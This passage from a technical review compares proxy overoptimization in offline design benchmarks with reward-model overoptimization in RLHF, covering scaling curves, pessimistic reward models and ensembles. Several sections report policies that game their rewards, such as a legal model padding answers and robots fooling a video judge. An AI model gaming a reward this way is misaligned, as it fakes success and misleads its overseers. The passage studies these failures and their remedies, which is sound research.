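| Conservative objective models | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Model inversion networks | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.13 |

(Model inversion networks generate a design from a desired score. The main results table gives them 0.445 on Ant, which repeats another method's figure and would put their best candidate below their median. The raw scores in the appendix work out to 0.91.)

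CMA-ES, run here on a surrogate, ranks first by best score and last by median score. At least half of its candidates are about as bad as the worst body in the dataset or worse, which is consistent with severe overoptimization. Its best score varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.73, while its median hardly varies. *Rethinking Learnability* reports a similar best score for CMA-ES, averaging 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.75, the highest Ant result among its 25 methods. A score above 1 beats every body that Trabucco and colleagues found by searching on the simulator directly. Such a score could come from an unusually good robot or from a bug in the simulator, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

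The gap between the best and median scores is not always so wide. On Superconductor, gradient ascent has a best score of 0.52 and a median of 0.48, and both beat the best training material at 0.40, at least according to the random forest. On NAS, REINFORCE ended with networks that were 39.7% accurate, while even the worst training design reached 59.3%. Its best and median scores were identical, presumably because its candidates had collapsed into a single design, so reporting the best score did not hide the failure.

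The median also has a weakness, because a method can get a respectable median score by barely changing the training designs. On four of the tasks, the median score for Bayesian optimization is within 0.002 of the best training design's score, which suggests that many of its candidates are training designs with little or no change. Neither measure includes the surrogate's predictions, so neither shows how much the surrogate overestimated the designs.

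When the oracle is noisy or learned, taking the maximum also introduces a small case of the overoptimization that the benchmark is meant to study. If all 128 candidates were equally good and the oracle's errors were independent and normal, the winner's score would exceed its true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the error, on average.

### Scoring the whole search

Scoring only the finished candidates also doesn't show when a search went wrong. Design-Bench always runs gradient ascent for 200 steps, and Trabucco and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how to choose that number offline. *SOO-Bench* (Qian et al., 2025) is a newer benchmark built around this difficulty. It tests whether a method beats the offline dataset stably throughout optimization, which Design-Bench can hardly evaluate. Kim and colleagues explain that SOO-Bench's stability metric uses the true score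 of every intermediate design to check whether these designs outperform the best one in the data.

Suppose the best design in the data scores 0.5. One search reaches 0.9 at step 50 and falls to 0.3 by step 200, while another climbs to 0.6 and stays there. The first search has the better peak, but someone who can't see the true scores wouldn't know to stop at step 50. A stability metric ranks the second search higher. The metric would measure overoptimization directly if researchers also recorded the surrogate's prediction at each step.

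Scoring every step requires an oracle that takes little compute. Several of the *SOO-Bench* tasks are spacecraft routes, which a computer can evaluate from a model of the flight. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes two such tasks, a mission to Saturn and a mission to the comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. Each has 22 variables, and the goal is to minimize the total change in velocity that the spacecraft needs.

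The robot simulators are slower. Trabucco and colleagues say they take little compute, which is fair for scoring 128 designs, but *Rethinking Learnability* considers Design-Bench evaluations too computationally demanding for a detailed study of search paths. It gives up the realism of the robots and instead uses two classic mathematical functions of 5 to 20 variables, one with many local peaks and one with a long, narrow valley. It samples 50,000 points from each, removes the top 40% by score, and then computes the true score of every point on the paths that different methods generate.

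Other newer tasks have more than one objective. *Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (Xue, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for such problems. In one of its tasks, the hopping robot has to move forward fast and jump high. The simulator scores speed and height separately, so an experimenter could optimize a surrogate for a weighted mixture of the two and see whether speed or height suffers.

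### Choosing a model without the true objective

Whichever oracle a benchmark uses, the developers of a method should consult it only at the end, so they need another way to choose between versions of their model. Machine-learning researchers normally use a validation set, which is data kept out of training, but Design-Bench doesn't define one. A random part of the training data would be a poor substitute because it would contain the same kind of low-scoring designs as the rest, and the aim is to find better ones.

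Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, split the data by score instead. For Ant and D'Kitty, they trained on the 10,004 lowest-scoring designs and used the other 15,005 for validation. The Superconductor oracle had already been trained on every material in the dataset, so a validation model trained on all of them would have been nearly a copy of it. As a compromise, they put a random half of the high-scoring materials in the validation set and reserved the other half for the oracle.

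The study used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a design in many small steps and can take a desired score as input. The experimenters trained them on low-scoring designs and then requested scores as high as those in the validation set. A second neural network, trained on both sets, predicted how good the resulting designs were. The five signs of success that they compared, mentioned earlier, were:

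- Predicted reward, the average predicted score of the 128 designs that the validation network rates highest.
- Agreement, the average squared difference between the score requested and the score predicted.
- Fréchet distance, which compares the generated designs with the validation designs as two groups, using the average and spread of their features inside the validation network.
- Density and coverage, which measures how many generated designs lie near real ones and how many real ones have a generated design nearby.
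- Denoising loss, the diffusion model's error when it removes noise from validation designs that it never saw in training.

To test these signs, Beckham and colleagues averaged the true scores of the 128 designs, so every bad design lowered the average. Across seven combinations of dataset and type of diffusion model, agreement tracked the true score best in three, Fréchet distance in two, and predicted reward and denoising loss in one each.

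There is good reason to expect agreement to beat predicted reward. In an example from Beckham's later reflection, someone requests a design with a score of 50 and gets one with a predicted score of 1,000, which greatly improves predicted reward but makes agreement much worse. A prediction that far above the request is more likely to be an error in the network than a design that good, so a measure that penalizes it should be harder to exploit.

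The results support this only weakly. If five equally good metrics won at random, one would win at least three of seven contests about two-thirds of the time. The best metric was also picked and assessed on the same data, so Beckham thinks the ideal check would have been to try the metrics on new tasks. By the time he realized how much this mattered, he was burned out from the project. Beckham and colleagues also warn that the ranking may not hold for other kinds of generative model or for discrete designs such as DNA.

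On Hopper, the validation network was poor and none of the five signs worked well. The dataset had only 3,200 examples of designs with 5,126 numbers each. Denoising loss did best, and it is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on the validation network.

The most important setting was guidance strength. Stronger guidance pushes the diffusion model's designs toward the requested score but makes them less varied. With too much guidance, designs meant to be excellent could turn out to be bad, and with too little, the model missed the best kinds of design. Raising guidance strength thus increases optimization pressure, much as weakening the KL penalty does in policy training.

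On Superconductor, the diffusion models reached 0.66, compared with 0.52 for the best earlier method. Beckham and colleagues say that a direct comparison is difficult because they used a held-out validation set to choose their models. The validation network and the oracle were also trained on many of the same high-scoring materials, so they may share errors, and using the network to choose a model may favour designs that the oracle scores too highly. A laboratory would have to make and test some of the proposed materials to find out whether their scores are too high.

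Beckham, who has since left academia, describes a similar pattern in industry in his reflection. Teams rely on proxy metrics because they are cheap and give a sense of progress, but the metrics are brittle and full of edge cases. He concludes that "sooner or later, all roads lead to human feedback models", because human feedback, though noisy and expensive, is the only thing that consistently captures what people care about.

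## Learned reward models tested against a known or stand-in truth

Whether design testbeds are informative about language models depends on how learned reward models behave under optimization. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a gold reward model stands in for the truth, though in a few experiments a program can check the outcome.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Most of this work builds on the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. OpenAI had built this "gold" model for InstructGPT, an early assistant. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons without human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion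 parameters on 90% of the comparisons and used the rest to measure the proxies' errors.

They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning and recorded the gold score along the way. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0 and the gold score had a standard deviation of 1.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls. On a single question it jumps about, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

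| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores "pothole" slightly above "sponge", even though "sponge" is the right answer. So an experiment like this measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, which itself scores some answers oddly.

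### Two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. (KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like a distance.) For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

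The fitted number $\alpha$ measures the initial gain, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$. The peak is then at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 draws:

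| n | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

With these values the gold score wouldn't return to zero until $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion draws.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 55. Raising $\beta$ by 10%, to 0.22, moves it to 32.

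Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, which is the strongest evidence for it. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near that point, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

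They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, so the curves predict how good the responses will be but not how much the proxy will overrate them.

The reinforcement-learning curve also seems to describe training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to models trained with methods such as direct preference optimization, using their win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

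The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is reliable for long responses but not for every design problem. It overstates the divergence when a single output has an appreciable starting probability. In Wahi's five-output model, for instance, the output that proxy A scores highest has a starting probability of 0.5%, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 200$, or 5.3, but the formula gives 7.3 at n = 4,096. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an estimator that accounts for the output's starting probability.

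### Size and accuracy of the reward model

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every size with the same $\alpha$ and explain all the differences by a $\beta$ that fell as the proxy grew. They attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, so by their interpretation a larger reward model stays reliable further from its training data.

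They also suspected that a proxy's error on held-out comparisons determines how robust it is to optimization, regardless of its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Their data gave this idea weak support. If it were true in general, developers could choose a reward model by its accuracy on a test set.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found several exceptions, in which a more accurate reward model trained a worse policy. Their reward models were language models that judged pairs of short stories. Some wrote out their reasoning before naming the better story, and others named it at once. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the judges that answered at once trained better policies in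 seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the gold model. Similarly, one version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The gold model may share preferences with the judges it favours, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of judge. It answers at once, as they do, and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as both kinds. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger model to compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the answer-at-once side in only 42 of 80 cases. In one run, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line. The gold model couldn't penalize this repetition because it compared only one pair of stories at a time.

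### The amount of preference data

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training the proxy on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't vary as neatly with the amount of data as with proxy size, so the experiments produced no rule for how much data a given amount of optimization needs.

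Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *REVISITING SCALING LAWS FOR REWARD OPTIMIZATION*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only a fraction $p$ of responses are suitable for any given prompt. They prove that a policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the start, can gain no more than

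$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable response among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the bound stops rising once the KL divergence reaches about 13.

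To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between $M = 600$ and $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and another 500-fold increase would raise it by only 22%.

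The growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ (99.0%) fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better.

The fit is also better evidence for the formula than for its derivation. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, yet every response in the test was new. The proxies must have generalized from similar responses, which the model represents only loosely through $p$. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. It gives an upper bound, and the learner that comes close to this bound in the proof makes the best possible use of its data, so extra optimization does it no harm. A theory of the fall would have to describe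 the overconfident errors that real proxies make.

Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates training under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more. It started out better and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This is surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, but Gao and colleagues caution that two sizes are too few to reveal a trend.

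Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes and got a less reassuring result. When the judge supplying the reward reasoned before answering, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best gold rating near the end of training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, though the largest policy also had the highest peak. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better.

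The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because one located the peak by KL divergence and the other by training step. If larger policies move further per step, they could peak at an earlier step but at the same divergence. In the earlier experiment, though, the larger policy moved less per step. The finding that the peak doesn't depend on policy size therefore comes from one setup and may not hold for current reward models.

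The KL penalty also did less than its wide use suggests. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold rating with the weakest penalty they tried, which is consistent with this result if their training stopped before the gold rating peaked.

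A remedy for overoptimization that only slows optimization will look good in any experiment with a fixed number of steps, so a fair comparison requires plotting the true score against the distance the optimizer has moved.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate how much developers gain by refitting the reward model to new comparisons partway through training. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

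$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Relabelling therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Together, these strong assumptions imply that each round can raise the gold score as much as the first, so four rounds would quadruple the highest achievable gold score. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

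In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score became negative at KL divergences above about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setup.

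Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably in part because it used more data. But training only on comparisons from the latest 1,000 prompts also beat the first round by a wide margin, so data from close to the current policy helps even when the amount stays the same.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by going back to the original policy at the start of each round. The formula's assumption that distances add up instead describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. When they trained that way, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This doesn't quite refute the formula, since their rounds were long enough to overoptimize and the formula predicts better results from many short ones. But it suggests that a bad round can do lasting damage,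 which the formula leaves out.

### Legal questions with known answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used yes-or-no legal questions with known answers, whereas the experiments above all use a learned model as the truth. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximize a score for citations, legal jargon and length. The average score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 (chance level) to 0.072.

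A limit on response length can explain the fall. The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, but the experimenters cut off every response at 256 tokens. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. As a result, responses grew until they reached the limit, and the share with a readable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Among the 35 or so test responses that still gave an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but that is too few responses to show whether the model's legal reasoning changed. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of tokens.

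The proxy here is a formula that the experimenters wrote, not a learned reward model, so the case resembles the flawed docking score more than an overrated protein. More preference data would not fix it, but asking for the answer first might. Accuracy also did not rise at first. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 0.50 at training step 15, 0.44 at step 30 and 0.33 at step 45.

Sahoo and Shenk compare these checkpoints with the curves of Gao and colleagues, but the two sets of KL divergences are probably not on the same scale. Sahoo and Shenk report a divergence of 0.007 at step 45. If that were the divergence over whole responses, accuracy could change by at most six percentage points, apart from sampling noise, so the figure is more likely an average per token.

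### Robots trained on learned judges of video

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against reward models that estimate, from a video of the robot and its instruction, whether the robot succeeded. A program can check the true outcome using the simulator's record of which objects moved, which the reward model never receives. The truth comes from a simulator, as in the robot tasks of Design-Bench, while the proxy is a large pretrained model like those used for chatbots.

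In the main task, the robot has to open the middle one of several drawers. The starting policy did so in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

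Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on the true objective. Robometer helped if only success matters. But if opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, training made the robot very slightly worse, and the success rate alone would not show this.

Robometer's overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to recognize. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

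Luo and colleagues explain the result with the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Under light optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the policy's overall average. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes should become more common. For a rough estimate of the size of the effect, we can give every attempt the average reward for its type and choose a penalty weight of 0.5. The formula then gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, while the trained robots reached 27% and 25%.

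The same formula also covers cases where the proxy score rises while success falls. If wrong-object failures receive the highest scores, strong optimization shifts probability from successes to those failures. This happened in two drawer runs in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer its movements.

The rule uses only the starting policy's behaviour, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and not a similar decoy, they predicted that Robometer would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

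The problem also carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

After each attempt, their repair uses the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and redraw the video frames, which Robometer then scores. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets little credit. Training on this corrected reward raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. The repair needs no labels, but it works only where a simulator can undo part of what happened, and there is no obvious way to do that for a paragraph of text.

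### What design problems have reproduced

The true score can rise and then fall in design problems, as it does in language. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient ascent on a surrogate for stretches of DNA that control gene activity first raised the oracle's score sharply and then lowered it, while the surrogate's prediction kept rising.

Some evidence also suggests that better data reduces overoptimization in both fields, though the design evidence is indirect. In the dispute over molecule generators, better predictive models closed the gap between the objective and the control scores. The kind of data matters too. The language experiments use comparisons between the policy's own responses, good and bad, whereas design benchmarks often keep only low-scoring designs for training. In the worked Ehrlich example, adding more low-scoring designs would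 not have corrected the surrogate's main error.

Neither curve seems to have been tested on design problems. A true score that rises and then falls doesn't necessarily fit them. For example, in Wahi's model with proxy A, a best-of-n curve drawn through the start and the peak at n = 8 would give a gain of more than 0.2 at n = 64, but the exact gain is 0.05. Both curves also fall without limit, while the true score of a feasible Ehrlich sequence stays between 0 and 1, so at best they could hold over a limited range.

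To test Gao and colleagues' formulas, researchers would have to replace plain gradient ascent with a generative policy. Gradient ascent returns a single design, which in a continuous space has an infinite KL divergence from any smooth starting distribution, so there would be no finite distance to plot. On an Ehrlich function, an experimenter could fit surrogates of several sizes, fit the formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then check it at n = 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did, but with exact true scores.

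The rule for data would be even easier to test, because its derivation isn't specific to language. If each of $M$ designs has a measured score, the same derivation gives a ceiling that depends on $\log(1 + pM)$ instead of $\log(1 + 2pM)$. It assumes that true scores are independent and normally distributed, which isn't the case for Ehrlich functions, so if the rule fit them well, that would suggest that the ceiling's slow growth doesn't depend on those assumptions.

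No one appears to have tested whether overoptimization is also independent of policy size in design problems. An experimenter could train a small and a large sequence model on the same designs, optimize both against one surrogate, and compare the KL divergences at which their true scores peak. Recording training steps as well would show whether the two language experiments have conflicting results or only used different measures of progress.

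## Which remedies hold up in both settings

A remedy transfers if it helps learned reward models about as much as it helps design surrogates. Nobody seems to have published a test of one remedy in both settings, so the evidence comes from separate experiments that measure success in different ways. Design-Bench scores a method by the best of its 128 candidates, while experiments on language models usually average over many responses. Small differences in a remedy's effect between the two settings therefore mean little, but we can still compare whether it helped, did nothing or did harm.

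### Pessimistic proxies

In the conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues, each training update starts from a design in the dataset and follows 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate to an end point, which the surrogate may well overrate. The update then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat f(x)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right]$$

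Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mu$ is the distribution of end points and $\alpha$ is the weight on pessimism. The squared error fits the surrogate to the measurements, as in ordinary training. The average over $\mu$ lowers predictions at the end points. Alone, it would also lower predictions for measured designs, so Trabucco and colleagues subtract the average over $D$, which raises them again.

We can work out the effect by assuming that the surrogate can take any value at each design and that the end points stay fixed. A single design $x$ then contributes $\alpha(\mu(x) - D(x))\hat f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(x)(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2$ to the loss, apart from a constant due to noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

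$$\hat f(x) = f(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right)$$

If a design makes up 2% of the dataset but 10% of the end points, its prediction is too low by $4\alpha$. A measured design that is never an end point gets a prediction that is too high by $\alpha$. These corrections average to zero over the dataset but lower the average prediction over the end points. For a design outside the dataset, $D(x)$ is zero and the formula gives no finite value. In practice, the network is smooth, so its predictions for such designs depend on its predictions for nearby ones, and the amount of pessimism far from the data depends on the network.

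A good value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the scores. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit $\tau$ on how far the average prediction at the end points may exceed the average prediction on the data, and adjust $\alpha$ during training to meet it. After normalizing the scores, they use $\tau = 0.5$ for all continuous tasks and $\tau = 2$ for all discrete ones. The final search starts from the best training design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training lowered the predictions.

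With a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction at the end points is provably no higher than the average true score there. The proof assumes, among other things, that neither the objective nor the surrogate changes too abruptly. Individual designs can still be overrated, and the bound doesn't imply that the designs are good.

The Design-Bench results of Trabucco and colleagues include this method, plain gradient ascent and two ensembles of five surrogates:

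| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent | Minimum of five | Mean of five | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.633 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.445 | 0.944 |
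| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 1.586 | 2.056 |

The conservative model beats plain gradient ascent on six of the eight tasks, and it is the only one of the ten methods tested to beat the best training design on all eight. Its gains on the three robot tasks are large compared with the variation between runs. The gains on TF Bind 10 and NAS may be due to chance, and the published ChEMBL scores are doubtful for the reasons given earlier. On TF Bind 8 the two methods score about the same. The original paper on conservative objective models reports 0.945 for its method on that task, which differs from the score compared here by more than the gap between the two methods.

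On Superconductor, pessimism lowered the score from 0.518 to 0.439. The penalty may have been too strong for this task. But pessimism would also remove some of the score that comes from errors the surrogate shares with the random-forest oracle, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse materials.

Trabucco and colleagues also plotted the true score at each step of the search, and the conservative model's designs kept their high scores for longer than those from plain gradient ascent. They report that raising $\tau$ made the search more stable, although in their formula a higher $\tau$ means less pessimism. Either their description reverses the direction of the effect, or something other than pessimism contributes to the stability.

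Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply nearly the same loss to reward models. They find overrated responses with best-of-64 instead of gradient ascent, lower the reward model's scores for them relative to its scores for a reference policy's responses, and penalize errors in predicting the recorded preferences. They then trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged the results against summaries written by people:

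| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

As on the robot tasks, pessimism prevented the collapse that unrestricted optimization would have caused. But it did little better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and combining pessimism with the penalty did worse than using either alone. The results also show that a policy can move far from its starting point and remain good, so a high KL divergence is not harmful in itself.

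In a second task, the policy continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a gold model's scores served as ground truth. The average score was 98.3 with the pessimistic reward model, 91.8 with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and 95.0 with direct preference optimization.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds responses that fool the reward model to its training data and reports that this makes the model harder for policies to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used similarly hardened reward models to train Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The policies drifted less from their starting points, and an AI judge preferred the results. In both settings, then, finding overrated outputs during training and lowering their scores reduces overoptimization, though most of the evidence for language models comes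 from AI judges.

### Does early caution backfire later?

*Pessimism's Paradox* seems to contradict this, because stricter offline training led to more reward hacking online in its experiment. The policy was Qwen3-14B, the proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true reward was the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly. As the conservatism parameter β rose from 0.31 to 1.00 to 2.38, the measured damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

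The two kinds of conservatism differ, however. A conservative objective model is a pessimistic proxy. In direct preference optimization, β keeps the policy close to a reference model and has no effect on the later reward models, which were ordinary ones. Averaging their scores did not make them pessimistic. The experiment therefore doesn't test the remedy that worked on Design-Bench, but Xu and colleagues do.

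The experiment is also weak evidence for its conclusion. β scaled the KL penalty in the online stage too, so stricter offline training was not the only difference between the runs. With only three values of β, the damage would rise in order by chance one time in six. The three policies' outputs were about equally varied, with a measured entropy of 0.81 to 0.82, which counts against the proposed explanation. The derivation in the appendix also gives the opposite relationship between β and entropy from the one it is supposed to prove.

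The measure of damage may also be flawed. It divides the proxy and true scores by their starting values, subtracts the true ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up only the positive gaps. The gap was mostly negative, meaning that by this measure the true score had grown more than the proxy. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula then divides by about 0.00000012 and turns a later accuracy of 36% into a ratio of three million. In such a run, every checkpoint with some correct answers would add nothing to the measured damage, however badly the policy was exploiting the proxy.

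None of this counts against pessimistic proxies. It is still unknown whether caution in one stage makes the next stage worse for language models, and nobody seems to have tested this on a design problem.

### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces one proxy with several that differ in their random starting weights or training order. The optimizer can maximize their average, which cancels some of the independent errors, or their minimum, which also penalizes disagreement. If five predictions for a design are normally distributed around a common mean with standard deviation $s$, their minimum is on average $1.16s$ below that mean. Using the minimum therefore lowers the design's score by an average of about 0.12 when $s = 0.1$ and 1.16 when $s = 1$.

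The minimum is noisier than the average, with a standard deviation of $0.67s$ compared with $0.45s$. Taking the minimum therefore helps only if the proxies disagree more about overrated designs than about good ones.

On Design-Bench, the minimum and mean ensembles both scored higher than a single surrogate on Ant but stayed below the best training design. They also scored higher on ChEMBL, D'Kitty and Hopper, although the Hopper results varied too much between runs to be conclusive. On the other tasks they made little difference. The two ensembles' scores were within one standard deviation of each other on every task, so penalizing disagreement had no visible benefit beyond averaging.

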